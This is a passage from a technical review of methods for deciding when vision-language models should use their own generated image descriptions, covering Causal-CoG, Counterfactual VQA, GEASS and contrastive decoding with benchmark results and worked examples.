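Zhao and colleagues' definitions closely follow those in *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020), where VQA stands for visual question answering. Niu and colleagues wanted to stop models from guessing the answer from the question without using the picture. On an early benchmark, a model could answer "tennis" to every question about sport and be right about 40% of the time, or "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" and be right about 90% of the time.

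Their causal graph has the question, the image, the answer, and the knowledge that the model gets by combining the question with the image. The direct effect of the question on the answer is the guess that the model would make without any such knowledge. To measure it, they compare the model's score for each answer when it has only the question with its score when it has nothing. In their notation, $Z$ is the score for one answer, $q$, $v$ and $k$ are the question, the image and the combined knowledge, and a star means that the model doesn't get that input:

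$$\mathrm{NDE} = Z_{q,v^*,k^*} - Z_{q^*,v^*,k^*}, \qquad \mathrm{TIE} = Z_{q,v,k} - Z_{q,v^*,k^*}.$$

The model then gives the answer with the highest TIE. For example, suppose a model is shown a picture of green bananas and asked what colour they are. With the picture, it gives "yellow" a score of 3.0 and "green" 2.8 (these numbers are invented), so it would normally answer yellow. From the question alone, it gives "yellow" 2.5 and "green" 1.0, because most bananas it learned about were yellow. Subtracting the question-only scores leaves 0.5 for "yellow" and 1.8 for "green", so the model answers green.

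Niu and colleagues tested this on VQA-CP v2, a benchmark in which the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test data, so guessing the common answer fails. With one base model, accuracy rose from 38.46% to 55.05%. Much of the gain came from changing the training to add separate parts to the network for the question alone and the image alone. In their rerun, the base model scored 37.09%, the new training raised this to 48.27%, and the subtraction added the last 6.78 points. On VQA v2, where the training and test answers are similar and guessing the common answer helps, the same model's accuracy fell from 63.10% to 60.94%.

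Causal-CoG uses the terms NDE and TIE for a different purpose than *Counterfactual VQA* does. NDE is the effect of the question in *Counterfactual VQA*, which removes it as a bias, but the effect of the image in Causal-CoG, which keeps it as a baseline. *Counterfactual VQA* keeps the sign of the difference for each answer, so its TIE can identify "green" as the answer that gained most from the image. Causal-CoG's TIE gives only the distance that the probabilities moved, so the vote has to choose the answer.

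Causal-CoG also departs from the textbook definition of a natural direct effect, which Niu and colleagues set out. Under that definition, a researcher measuring the image's direct effect should hold the description at whatever it would have been without the image, so the model would still have some text to read, perhaps a generic description. Causal-CoG gives the model no description, so its TIE includes any effect of having more text in the input. Comparing each description with neutral filler, as Li and Zhang later did, would remove that effect but would require one more run.

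Results can depend heavily on what the model gets in place of a missing input. Niu and colleagues reached 55.05% accuracy when they assumed that the model would guess evenly among all the answers. When they used the frequencies of the training answers instead, accuracy was 38.06%, about the same as the unmodified model's. A similar choice arises in Causal-CoG's question-only run, which leaves out the image. Using a blank or blurred picture instead could give a different NDE and so a different decision.

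*Treble Counterfactual VLMs* (2025) later applied the idea to a model's internal representations. To reduce false statements about images, it estimates the direct effects of the image and the text separately, by disturbing each one and measuring how the representations shift.

### Results on ten benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues ran Causal-CoG on ten sets of questions. MME, SEEDBench and MMBench cover many skills, from recognising objects to reasoning. POPE contains questions about whether objects are present, VSR and Winoground test spatial and other relations, and OK-VQA requires outside knowledge. VQAv2 and GQA contain general questions about photographs, and VizWiz contains questions from blind people about photographs they took. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

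| Benchmark | LLaVA, direct | LLaVA, Causal-CoG | LLaVA-v1.5, direct | LLaVA-v1.5, Causal-CoG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 57.49 | 61.23 | 72.27 | 71.84 |
| SEEDBench | 38.65 | 40.66 | 45.45 | 45.93 |
| MMBench | 41.16 | 43.52 | 43.96 | 45.43 |
| POPE | 64.55 | 70.85 | 85.76 | 86.34 |
| VSR | 55.56 | 58.92 | 58.02 | 61.62 |
| Winoground | 61.25 | 66.25 | 63.75 | 66.25 |
| OK-VQA | 30.36 | 32.74 | 33.92 | 34.92 |
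| VQAv2 | 43.10 | 49.44 | 52.89 | 54.34 |
| VizWiz | 28.54 | 42.23 | 39.21 | 46.64 |
| GQA | 37.71 | 41.45 | 49.64 | 48.77 |

LLaVA improved on all ten benchmarks, by 4.9 points on average. LLaVA-v1.5 improved on eight and lost 0.43 points on MME and 0.87 on GQA, for an average gain of 1.7 points over all ten. Both losses are small (the one on GQA is 11 questions out of 1,257) and could be due to chance. Still, the paper's conclusion that accuracy improves on all ten benchmarks is true only of LLaVA, the older model.

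The models tested are now three years old, and their scores don't apply to current ones. Even within the paper, the better model gained less on nine of the ten benchmarks. The third model, MiniGPT-4, improved on all seven subtasks that Zhao and colleagues list for it, but some of those gains appear to come from only one or two extra correct answers.

The largest gain was on VizWiz, where LLaVA's direct score was very low. Zhao and colleagues took the questions for VizWiz and four other benchmarks from *ReForm-Eval* (2023), which turns older tests into multiple-choice questions. For VizWiz, *ReForm-Eval* kept the correct answer and used ChatGPT to write three plausible wrong ones, except for yes/no questions, which have only two options. Random guessing would therefore score 25% or slightly more, compared with LLaVA's direct score of 28.54%.

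Changing answers at random barely lowers the accuracy of a model that is nearly guessing. If a description changed 100 of LLaVA's VizWiz answers at random, each to one of the other three options, about 29 right answers would become wrong, and a third of the 71 wrong ones, or about 24, would become right. The net loss is only five, so a description needs to be just slightly better than random to raise accuracy. LLaVA-v1.5 was right on 72% of MME's yes/no questions, so 100 random changes there would make 72 right answers wrong and correct 28, a net loss of 44. A description would have to be much better than random to raise accuracy in that case. This could explain why influence was such a useful signal for the weaker model.

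The low starting score may also be partly due to how the test was run. *ReForm-Eval* found that one version of LLaVA averaged 44.0% on its visual reasoning questions when the model had to write out its choice, and 58.9% when the researchers picked the option the model was most likely to write. Those averages include other datasets, and the prompts were different, so they aren't directly comparable with Zhao and colleagues' figures. But LLaVA's direct answers might have scored higher with another scoring method, leaving less for the descriptions to improve.

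### How much the gate contributes

Causal-CoG differs from a direct answer in several ways: the model reads a description, it has many descriptions to choose from, the gate rejects some of them, and the vote favours the influential ones. Zhao and colleagues ran LLaVA with some of these parts removed. The table gives the VizWiz results, with the number of correct answers out of 431, and the average over all ten benchmarks.

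| Condition | VizWiz score | VizWiz answers correct | Ten-benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.54 | 123 | 45.84 |
| One description, always used | 38.05 | 164 | 48.90 |
| Many descriptions, plain vote, no gate | 38.75 | 167 | 48.28 |
| Many descriptions, plain vote, gate | 38.05 | 164 | 48.67 |
| Many descriptions, weighted vote, no gate | 38.98 | 168 | 47.57 |
| Full method | 42.23 | 182 | 50.73 |

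Most of the 13.69-point gain on VizWiz comes from giving the model a description. A single description, used for every question, adds 9.51 points. Using many descriptions and a weighted vote adds another 0.93, and the gate adds the last 3.25, which is 14 questions. Averaged over the ten benchmarks, one description accounts for about three of the five points gained.

A difference of 14 questions is weak evidence. If the gate changed whether the answer was right on 50 of the 431 questions, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about seven in either direction, half of what was observed. The results on the other benchmarks are much stronger evidence. With the weighted vote, the gate raised accuracy on all ten. On SEEDBench, which has 14,233 questions, it added 3.06 points, or about 435 correct answers, far more than chance could plausibly produce. On SEEDBench, OK-VQA and Winoground,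 using the descriptions without the gate was less accurate than answering directly, but using them with the gate was more accurate. Zhao and colleagues also counted the flips on some benchmarks and found that corrective flips outnumbered harmful ones where TIE was greater than NDE.

The gate raises accuracy by an average of only 0.4 points with a plain vote, in which every description counts equally, compared with 3.2 points with the weighted vote. With the plain vote, it raises accuracy on seven benchmarks and lowers it on three, including VizWiz, where the model answers three fewer questions correctly.

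The weighting depends on the gate in the same way. Without the gate, it does better than a plain vote on four benchmarks, by at most 0.55 points, ties on OK-VQA, and does worse on the other five, with the largest loss on VQAv2 (2.85 points). With the gate, it does better on all ten.

A likely reason is that the weighted vote lets a few unusual descriptions decide the answer, as in the example of one yes against four noes. When most descriptions change the answer little, the unusual one may well be wrong. The gate is based on average influence, so it blocks many of these questions and leaves the weighted vote to decide those where the descriptions matter more generally. Part of the gate's benefit therefore comes from reducing a problem that the weighting creates. A fairer test of the two together compares the full method with a plain vote without the gate. The full method scores 2.5 points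 higher on average, and it scores higher on every benchmark.

Zhao and colleagues tried two other ways to weight the votes, both with the gate. One used the model's own score for the answer, and the other used the similarity between the description and the image, measured by CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text. On VizWiz, these scored 37.59% and 37.82%, slightly below the plain vote's 38.05%. The similarity test wasn't very good, because CLIP reads at most 77 tokens and most of the descriptions were longer.

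They also tested LLaVA with two simpler aids. Averaging its answers over five system prompts (the general instructions at the start of a conversation) scored 29.47% on VizWiz, only four questions more than answering directly. Adding one worked example scored 32.25%. So, at least on this benchmark, a description helps more than running the model several times or giving it extra text to read.

### How many descriptions the method needs

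Most of the method's computation goes into writing the descriptions. With 40 descriptions, the model also has to score the full list of options 42 times: once from the question alone, once with the image, and once with each description.

Fewer descriptions would probably be enough. In a test on LLaVA with five of the benchmarks, going from 5 descriptions to 20 raised the average score only from 44.3% to 44.7%. The score on VSR fell slightly, and the score on VizWiz was highest with 10 descriptions.

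The vote also adds little. Setting $k$ to 1, so that the single most influential description decides the answer, did slightly better than the usual $k$ of 5 on four of the five benchmarks. On VizWiz, for example, it scored 42.92% against 42.23%. Causal-CoG's accuracy seems to come mostly from selecting an influential description. Consistent with this, accuracy fell when Zhao and colleagues skipped the top five descriptions and used those ranked 6th to 10th or lower.

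These tests suggest that the stated number of descriptions may be wrong. Setting $k$ to 20 gave exactly the same scores on all five benchmarks as counting every description. We would expect this if LLaVA had written 20 descriptions for each question, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had written 40.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that varied descriptions help. They tested this by changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The average across the five benchmarks was 45.0% at the usual temperature of 0.9 and 44.9% at 0.1, where the descriptions should be nearly identical. The best average was 45.6%, at 0.7, but scores on VSR were higher at the lower temperatures, so the evidence for variety is weak. If near-identical descriptions work about as well, a system could write one description, calculate its influence, and apply the same test with a small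 fraction of the computation.

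## Why a large effect can be a bad one

Causal-CoG's gate uses descriptions when they move the answer probabilities further than the image did. But a description can move the probabilities a long way towards the wrong answer, and nothing in the gate's calculation would reveal it. The argument has three premises:

1. A divergence is never negative, so it gives the size of a change but not its direction.
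2. The gate's only inputs are the answer probabilities from the question alone, with the image, and with the description.
3. A true description and an invented one can produce identical probabilities.

So no rule based only on those probabilities can distinguish the true description from the invented one. Giving the divergence a sign wouldn't solve this, because a signed difference shows that "yes" became more probable, but whether "yes" is correct depends on the picture.

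### A false acceptance and a false rejection

In the earlier worked example, the probability of "yes" was 0.50 from the question alone, 0.40 with the image and 0.85 with the description. Suppose two photographs of baggage halls both give these probabilities when the model is asked whether there is a monitor. The first hall has a small monitor, which the description correctly mentions. The second has no monitor, but the model's description mentions one. The gate uses the description both times, which changes the answer from no to yes, correctly for the first hall and wrongly for the second.

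| Case | Question alone | With image | With description | NDE | TIE | Gate's decision | Correct answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real monitor | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.007 | 0.164 | Use | Yes | Yes |
| Invented monitor | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.007 | 0.164 | Use | No | Yes |
| Hidden dog | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.281 | 0.242 | Discard | Yes | No |

Any other rule that uses only these three probabilities must also make the same decision for both halls, and it will be wrong about one of them.

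The last row is a false rejection. The model is asked whether there is a dog in the photograph, and the dog is half hidden under a table. The model misses it, and the image lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.60 to 0.05. The description mentions a tail and a lead, which raises the probability to 0.55, enough for the model to answer correctly. But TIE is smaller than NDE, so the gate discards the description and the answer stays wrong.

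The description failed the test because it didn't raise the probability of "yes" above 0.60, the model's probability from the question alone. When the image moves a yes/no answer one way and a single description moves it back, TIE exceeds NDE only if the description moves the probability past that starting value. This is a strange standard, since the starting value doesn't take the image into account. The more badly the model misreads the image, the further the description has to move the answer to pass.

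### How faulty text affects the measurement

Text containing an invented answer tends to have a large influence, because it states something definite. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) describes a test of language models on passages containing a planted false fact. With passages of 31 lines, the models that use attention, as most language models do, repeated the falsehood 93.5% to 100% of the time, even for facts they otherwise got right. A gate that accepts text because its influence is large would accept most text like this.

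A description that omits the relevant fact can have a large or a small influence on the answer. Li and Zhang's models sometimes treated an object that the description left out as absent from the picture. Suppose a model is asked whether there is a plant in a bathroom. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.50 from the question alone and 0.90 once it is given the image, which shows the plant. A description that omits the plant then lowers the probability to 0.40. NDE is 0.147 bits and TIE is 0.214 bits, so the gate uses the description and the answer becomes wrong, even though every sentence in the description is true.

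True but irrelevant text often has almost no influence, so it does no harm and the gate's decision doesn't matter. But this depends on the instructions. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model with three true passages on the wrong topic and an instruction to answer only from the context. The model declined to answer all 147 times, including on questions it could answer without the passages. Causal-CoG's multiple-choice questions don't include refusal as an option, but the result shows that irrelevant text can completely change what a model does.

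So low influence is fairly good evidence that the text doesn't matter, but high influence can come from any of the three faults or from an accurate, useful description.

### Whether influence predicts benefit on average

A gate can be useful without being right about every question. Suppose 100 questions give roughly the same three probabilities as the baggage halls, and the description's answer is correct on 70 of them. Using the description every time produces 30 errors, while discarding it produces 70. The gate can't separate those 30 errors from the correct answers, but accepting the description is still the better policy. The argument above rules out a perfect gate, but only experiments can show whether influence and benefit occur together often enough for a good one.

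Zhao and colleagues have some evidence that they do. In their counts, TIE was greater than NDE in most corrective flips, and NDE was greater in most harmful ones. The second result matters just as much as the first, because it means that the gate was mostly discarding descriptions that would have done harm.

The correlation also has a plausible explanation. A description can correct an answer only if it influences the model, and one that supplies missing evidence should influence it a lot. But a harmful flip requires influence too. The gate helps only if corrective flips outnumber harmful ones among the influential descriptions, which depends on how often the text is right, how often the model was already right, and what makes the model follow the text.

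Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give a formula for the first two of these. They studied answers proposed by a user or a tool rather than text the model wrote, but the arithmetic is the same. Let $G$ be the model's accuracy without the proposal, $P^+$ its accuracy when it reads a correct proposal, and $P^-$ its accuracy when it reads a wrong one. If $P^+$ is greater than $P^-$, reading the proposals raises accuracy when the share that are correct is greater than

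$$\bar{r} = \frac{G - P^-}{P^+ - P^-}.$$

In an invented example, two models follow the text equally closely. Both are right 95% of the time after a correct proposal and 15% of the time after a wrong one. Unaided, the weaker model is right 35% of the time and the stronger one 75%. The weaker model therefore gains if more than a quarter of the proposals are correct, but the stronger one gains only if more than three quarters are. If half are correct, both models are right 55% of the time, so the weaker model gains 20 points and the stronger one loses 20.

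Kawada and Kellis tested twelve models and found that the same evidence helped weaker models and harmed stronger ones. This pattern may partly explain why Causal-CoG helped LLaVA-v1.5 less than it helped LLaVA. A correlation between influence and benefit in one model is therefore weak evidence that a better model will show it too.

### Models' preference for generated passages

The correlation can also fail if models follow text for reasons unrelated to its truth. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, tested this by giving a model two passages that supported different answers, one that the model had written and one that a search system had retrieved from Wikipedia.

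The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and TriviaQA. The researchers first had the model answer from each passage separately. They kept a question only if each answer appeared word for word in its passage and exactly one of the two was correct. They also kept the two kinds of passage at nearly the same average length and put them in random order. The model then answered with both in its input. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, depending on which passage was right:

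| Model | Natural Questions: own passage right | Natural Questions: retrieved passage right | TriviaQA: own passage right | TriviaQA: retrieved passage right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.34 | 17.69 | 94.57 | 19.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.85 | 14.94 | 94.14 | 18.52 |
| Llama2-13b | 90.22 | 18.64 | 92.12 | 20.28 |
| Llama2-7b | 70.77 | 21.51 | 81.17 | 22.16 |

When only the retrieved passage was correct, no model scored above 22.16%, although each had answered all of these questions correctly when given that passage alone.

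These questions were selected and make up about a fifth of each dataset, so the low scores don't describe the models' overall accuracy. GPT-4's own passage was the correct one on 1,120 of its 1,883 Natural Questions items, so it would have scored 59.5% by always following that passage. It scored about 61.5%, so it was barely using the content of the two passages to decide which was right.

To measure the preference, Tan and colleagues define

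$$\mathrm{DiffGR} = \frac{\rho_{\text{gen}} - \rho_{\text{ret}}}{\rho_{\text{gen}} + \rho_{\text{ret}}},$$

where $\rho_{\text{gen}}$ is the share of answers that match the generated passage and $\rho_{\text{ret}}$ the share that match the retrieved one. It runs from −1, when the model always follows the retrieved passage, to 1, when it always follows the generated one. On questions where only the retrieved passage is right, the ideal is −1.

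A model may prefer its own passage because the passage agrees with the model's answer from memory. To test this, the researchers kept only the questions on which that answer differed from the answers in both passages. GPT-3.5 still gave the answer in its own wrong passage 67.83% of the time and the one in the correct retrieved passage 12.91% of the time, a DiffGR of 0.68, so agreement with memory can't be the main cause. Passage order didn't explain the preference either, since it remained when the retrieved passage came first.

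Tan and colleagues found better support for two other causes. The first is that generated passages resemble the question more than retrieved ones do, often repeating its wording. The preference was stronger where the gap in resemblance was larger, but this evidence is only correlational, because the researchers couldn't get the models to write passages that answered the question without resembling it. The second is that generated passages are complete, whereas retrieval systems cut articles into pieces of fixed length. When the researchers cut off the generated passages in the same way, Llama2-13b's DiffGR on Natural Questions fell from 0.61 to 0.22, and GPT-3.5's from 0.75 to 0.48.

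A passage can resemble the question and read as a complete piece whether or not it is true. Both features can increase its influence without making it more likely to help. Causal-CoG's descriptions may well have both features, because the model sees the question before writing them.

### Later tests of the preference

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) came to a different conclusion in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*. They had GPT-3.5 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model rewrite human-written passages, then replaced the correct answer in each rewrite with a false one. When given the true human passage and the altered version of its own rewrite, each model followed the true passage 67% to 81% of the time.

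The two results can be reconciled, because a rewritten passage keeps the content and structure of the original, which removes much of the difference that Tan and colleagues identified as the cause. When Chen and colleagues had the models write passages directly from a question and its answer, GPT-3.5 preferred its own passage 86% of the time on one dataset and 75% on the other. The Llama model showed little preference, and this test used only 100 passages. How closely a passage fits the question seems to matter more than whether the model wrote it.

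GPT-3.5 was worse at choosing true passages over false ones when it didn't already know the answer. On questions it never answered correctly from memory, it chose the true passage only 59% to 60% of the time, not far above chance. On such questions, the Llama model chose the true passage 75% of the time on one dataset and 57% on the other. A gate would have the most to gain from good text on questions that the model can't answer from memory.

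Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, gave four newer models of 8 to 12 billion parameters the same Wikipedia pages in fourteen forms, some rewritten by a language model and some shortened by other software. Three of the four models did about equally well with either kind, as long as the text still contained the answer. This is evidence against a general bias toward machine-written prose. But the models didn't have to choose between forms, so the result doesn't show what they would do when their own passage contradicts a retrieved one.

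Planting text in the input may also be a poor substitute for having the model write it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) used a prompt stating that GPT-5.5 had previously given a certain answer, followed by a document that contradicted that answer. The model followed the document 98.2% of the time. The results changed a great deal when models actually gave the answer in an earlier turn, although Google's Gemini still followed the document almost every time.

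In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of influence in real conversations. Another model judged that GPT-5.2 had wrongly carried over something from an earlier reply in 104 of 729 turns, or 14.3%. GPT-5.2 hadn't written those earlier replies, which came from the original chat logs. When the researchers replaced them with unrelated text of the same length, all 96 cases in the three main categories disappeared. This was to be expected, because a model can't carry over an error that is no longer in its input. A better comparison would replace each faulty reply with a correct one.

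Kawada and Kellis offer a further reason to worry about a model's own mistakes. They compare the odds a model gives a proposed answer $v$ over another answer $y$ before and after it reads the proposal:

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(y)} = w\,\log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)} + \phi.$$

Here $q$ is the probability before, $p$ is the probability after, $\phi$ is the push from the proposal, and $w$ is the weight the model gives its earlier preference. In arithmetic, $w$ was between 0.20 and 0.65. If the model originally found one wrong answer ten times more probable than another, and both get the same push with $w$ at 0.5, the first ends up with about 3.2 times the odds of the second. A wrong answer that the model already thought fairly likely therefore needs only a small push to become its answer. A model that writes its own context will probably state errors of this kind, and they can make the answer wrong even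 when their measured influence is small.

### Plausible text that is wrong

An obvious fix is to have a model judge whether the text fits the question before using it. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (Petroni, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) reports an early test of this with BERT, a 2018 model trained both to fill in missing words and to judge whether one piece of text plausibly follows another.

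The researchers gave BERT fill-in-the-blank questions about facts, such as a person's field of work, with four kinds of context. A separate language model wrote the generated passages. The retrieved passages came from a search of Wikipedia, the matched ones were Wikipedia extracts already paired with the question, and the misleading ones were about a different subject. These are the results on the largest set, T-REx, as percentages of its questions:

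| Context | Judged plausible | Answer improved | Answer worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 14.0 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Generated | 97.0 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Retrieved | 89.7 | 17.2 | 6.3 |
| Matched | 94.5 | 34.0 | 3.6 |

BERT was good at rejecting passages on the wrong subject, but it classified generated passages as plausible more often than any other kind, even though they worsened more answers than they improved. Across all the question sets, generated passages lowered average accuracy from 30.5% to 29.0%, while retrieved passages raised it to 42.8%.

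One question asked what position the Italian footballer Giacomo Tedesco plays. The generated passage said he could play fullback, wing or centre, which seems to describe a rugby player. BERT gave the passage the highest plausibility score and answered "fullback", but Tedesco is a midfielder. A passage generated in response to a question is nearly always about the question's subject, so testing whether the two belong together detects little.

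Petroni and colleagues also found that the probability of the correct answer changed more when BERT gave a passage a higher plausibility score. They describe this change as an increase, but they plotted its absolute size, which doesn't distinguish increases from decreases. The result therefore links plausibility to the size of a passage's effect, but doesn't show whether the passage helped.

The presence of the correct answer in the generated passage was a better guide. Of all T-REx answers, 4.6% improved and 2.0% worsened with a passage that contained the correct answer, while 2.5% improved and 6.2% worsened with one that didn't. But a gate can't use this test, because it would need the correct answer in advance.

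BERT is very old for this field, and a current model would judge a passage's relevance much better. It would still have trouble with a false statement that matches its own errors.

### Evidence from outside the model

To separate the two baggage halls, a gate needs an input that tends to differ depending on whether the monitor is real. Kawada and Kellis make a similar argument about the origin of a message. If a user could type exactly the text that a calculator would return, the text alone isn't enough to identify the source. A cryptographic tag that software checks outside the conversation can identify it, because the user can't forge the tag.

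A second source, such as a retrieved passage or a separate object detector, can play this role if it makes different mistakes from the model. Forty descriptions from the same model are much weaker evidence, because a model that misreads an image once may misread it the same way every time. Combining sources in the prompt is also risky. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible claim could reverse this preference. A gate should therefore count independent sources rather than repetitions.

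A verifier checks the answer or the text directly, and even a partial check can help. Kawada and Kellis use the sum 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. The last digits alone show that the answer must end in 7, so a verifier can reject 138 without doing the full calculation, though it can't reject 137. Such a check never rejects a correct answer, but it misses some wrong ones.

The verdict also has to determine whether the text is used. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it still adopted that answer 93% to 100% of the time when it appeared as evidence. Asking a model to check its description may therefore achieve little if the description stays in the input. It is safer for the gate to remove text that fails the check.

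Labelled examples show how often similar text helped, though not whether the text is right on a new question. A developer can count the flips at each level of influence and set the threshold from those counts. The same labels can also train a gate that uses other information. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict when keeping a model's earlier replies would produce a better response, using features such as the type of request, the length of the conversation and numerical summaries of its content. It kept over 99% of the performance of always including the replies, while using 87% of the tokens. Its labels came from GPT-5's preferences between responses, so the classifier also learns any errors GPT-5 makes as a judge.

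## Weighing confidence, information and disagreement: GEASS

Causal-CoG's gate depends only on how far the image and the description each move the answer probabilities. GEASS, from Li and Zhang, instead considers how confident the model is without the description, how much more certain the description makes it, and whether its answers with and without the description conflict. It combines these signals into a weight between 0 and 1, so a description can have part of its effect on the answer rather than all or none.

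### How GEASS calculates the weight

The model first writes one description of the image, in response to the instruction "Describe this image in detail". It then runs twice on each question, once with the image alone and once with the image and the description. Each run, or forward pass, gives a raw score $z(v)$, known as a logit, to every token $v$ that could come next. The model turns these scores into probabilities:

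$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z(v)}}{\sum_u e^{z(u)}}.$$

GEASS takes the highest probability in the direct pass as the model's confidence, $c$, and uses it to set a confidence gate, $\alpha$:

$$c = \max_v p_{\text{direct}}(v), \qquad \alpha = \sigma\big(-\beta(c-\tau)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The gate closes as confidence rises because a description can do little to help a model that is already confident and can still mislead it. The default threshold $\tau$ is 0.5, and $\beta$, which controls how sharply the gate closes, is 10. With these values, $\alpha$ is 0.5 at a confidence of 0.5, 0.12 at 0.7 and 0.02 at 0.9.

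An unsure model doesn't necessarily have a useful description, so GEASS also measures how much the description reduces the entropy $H$:

$$r = \frac{H(p_{\text{direct}}) - H(p_{\text{desc}})}{H(p_{\text{direct}}) + \epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The ratio stands in for coverage, which the system can't observe. A description that mentions what the question is about should make the model more decided, giving a positive $r$. One that leaves it out should have little effect or make the model less decided.

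The last signal is a penalty for conflict. Let $a$ be 1 if both passes rank the same token highest, and 0 if they don't. The weight for the description's evidence is

$$w = \sigma\big(\eta r - \lambda(1-a)c\big),$$

with defaults of $\eta = 5$ and $\lambda = 2$. Li and Zhang's reason for the penalty is that a description that contradicts the model may contain an invention, and one invention can do a great deal of damage. When the answers conflict, $w$ reaches one half only if entropy falls by the fraction $(\lambda/\eta)c$, or $0.4c$. A direct answer held at 0.55 requires a fall of 22%, and one held at 0.90 requires 36%.

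Finally, GEASS multiplies $\alpha$ by $w$ and moves the scores that fraction of the way towards the pass with the description:

$$z_{\text{final}} = z_{\text{direct}} + \alpha w\,(z_{\text{desc}} - z_{\text{direct}}).$$

The token with the highest final score is the answer. Because the two parts multiply, a low value of either is enough to suppress the description.

If both passes rank the same token highest, any mixture of their scores does too. The description can therefore change the answer only when the passes disagree, which is exactly when the penalty applies. GEASS would give the same answers if it left out $a$ and applied the penalty every time.

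### Worked cases

Suppose a model answers yes with probability 0.55, then answers no with probability 0.90 after reading the description it generated. Entropy falls from 0.993 to 0.469 bits, a relative drop of 0.528. The gate is $\sigma(-0.5)$, about 0.38, and the weight is $\sigma(5 \times 0.528 - 2 \times 0.55)$, about 0.82. The product of the gate and the weight is 0.31.

The answer depends on the score for yes minus the score for no, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. This difference is 0.20 in the direct pass and −2.20 with the description. Moving 31% of the way from the first value to the second gives −0.54, so the final answer is no, with a probability of 0.63. A product of 0.084 would have been enough to change the answer from yes to no, because the direct answer was so close to even.

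If the direct answer is instead yes at 0.90, with the same result from the description, the gate falls to 0.018. Entropy doesn't change, so the weight is only 0.14, and the product is 0.003. The answer stays yes at about 0.90. The table also applies GEASS to three of the invented cases used earlier to test Causal-CoG.

| Case | Direct answer | With description | Change in entropy | Gate | Weight | Product | Final answer |
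|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure model | Yes, 0.55 | No, 0.90 | −53% | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.31 | No, 0.63 |
| Confident model | Yes, 0.90 | No, 0.90 | 0% | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.003 | Yes, 0.90 |
| Baggage hall | No, 0.60 | Yes, 0.85 | −37% | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 | No, 0.51 |
| Omitted plant | Yes, 0.90 | No, 0.60 | +107% | 0.02 | <0.001 | <0.001 | Yes, 0.90 |
| Hidden dog | No, 0.95 | Yes, 0.55 | +247% | 0.01 | <0.001 | <0.001 | No, 0.95 |

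GEASS keeps the direct answer in the last three cases. For the bathroom plant, this avoids Causal-CoG's false acceptance. For the half-hidden dog, both methods make the same false rejection because the model is confidently wrong. The baggage hall is nearly a tie. GEASS answers no whether or not the hall has a monitor, and Causal-CoG answers yes both times, so each method is wrong about one of the two halls.

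When two options share all the probability, the more likely one has at least 0.5, so at the default threshold the gate never opens more than halfway and a description never gets more than half the weight. A description that raises the probability of the opposite answer to 0.90 changes the final answer only if the direct answer's probability was below about 0.62. If it raises it to 0.99, the limit is about 0.68. On yes/no questions, GEASS therefore replaces only low-confidence answers, and only with much more confident ones.

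Confidence can fall below 0.5 when three or more tokens share the probability. It is 0.42 and 0.38 in two of Li and Zhang's four examples, and the description gets a weight of about 0.6. Some of the tokens may represent the same answer, though. A model that splits its probability between "Yes" and "yes" would get a lower confidence score even if it gave no probability to any other answer.

### When the description is invented

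Suppose the first case concerns a photograph of an empty mug, and the question is whether the mug is empty. The model is unsure but leans towards yes. Its description then invents a mug full of coffee, which leads it to answer no with much more confidence. The numbers are exactly those in the first row, so GEASS changes the correct yes to no. The rule accepts a description when the model is unsure without it and more decided with it, and an invented description can make the model more decided as easily as a true one.

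Li and Zhang give an example of this in real models. Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL2-8B both wrongly answered no to a question about a beach photograph. A correct description, "a dog sitting on the beach", changed both answers to yes. When the description mentioned a cat instead, both models again changed their answers to yes and made up details to support it.

GEASS relies on the model rarely inventing objects when it describes an image. An early version of Li and Zhang's paper compares InternVL2-8B's descriptions of 500 photographs with the labelled objects. The descriptions omitted 1,647 objects and invented 82, a ratio of about 20 to 1. The paper leaves the counts for the other three models blank.

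Inventions are rarer than omissions but more likely to change the model's answer. In 100 tests on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an invention changed the answer 87% of the time and an omission 11% of the time. Applying these rates to the counts above gives about 71 changed answers from inventions and 181 from omissions, so inventions would cause more than a quarter of the changes. This estimate is rough because it combines two models and assumes one question about each object.

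### Subtracting the description instead

GEASS moves the answer towards the pass with the description. Contrastive decoding moves it away from a second pass that researchers expect to be misleading. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023), Leng, Zhang and colleagues make the second pass misleading by adding random noise to the image. Shown a black banana, a model increasingly favours yellow or green as the noise grows, because it falls back on what bananas usually look like. Their method, VCD, subtracts this tendency:

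$$z_{\text{VCD}} = z_{\text{image}} + s\,(z_{\text{image}} - z_{\text{noisy}}).$$

The strength $s$ is normally 1. Subtraction can also promote implausible tokens that score very low with the noisy image. To prevent this, VCD discards any token whose probability with the clear image is less than a tenth of the top token's.

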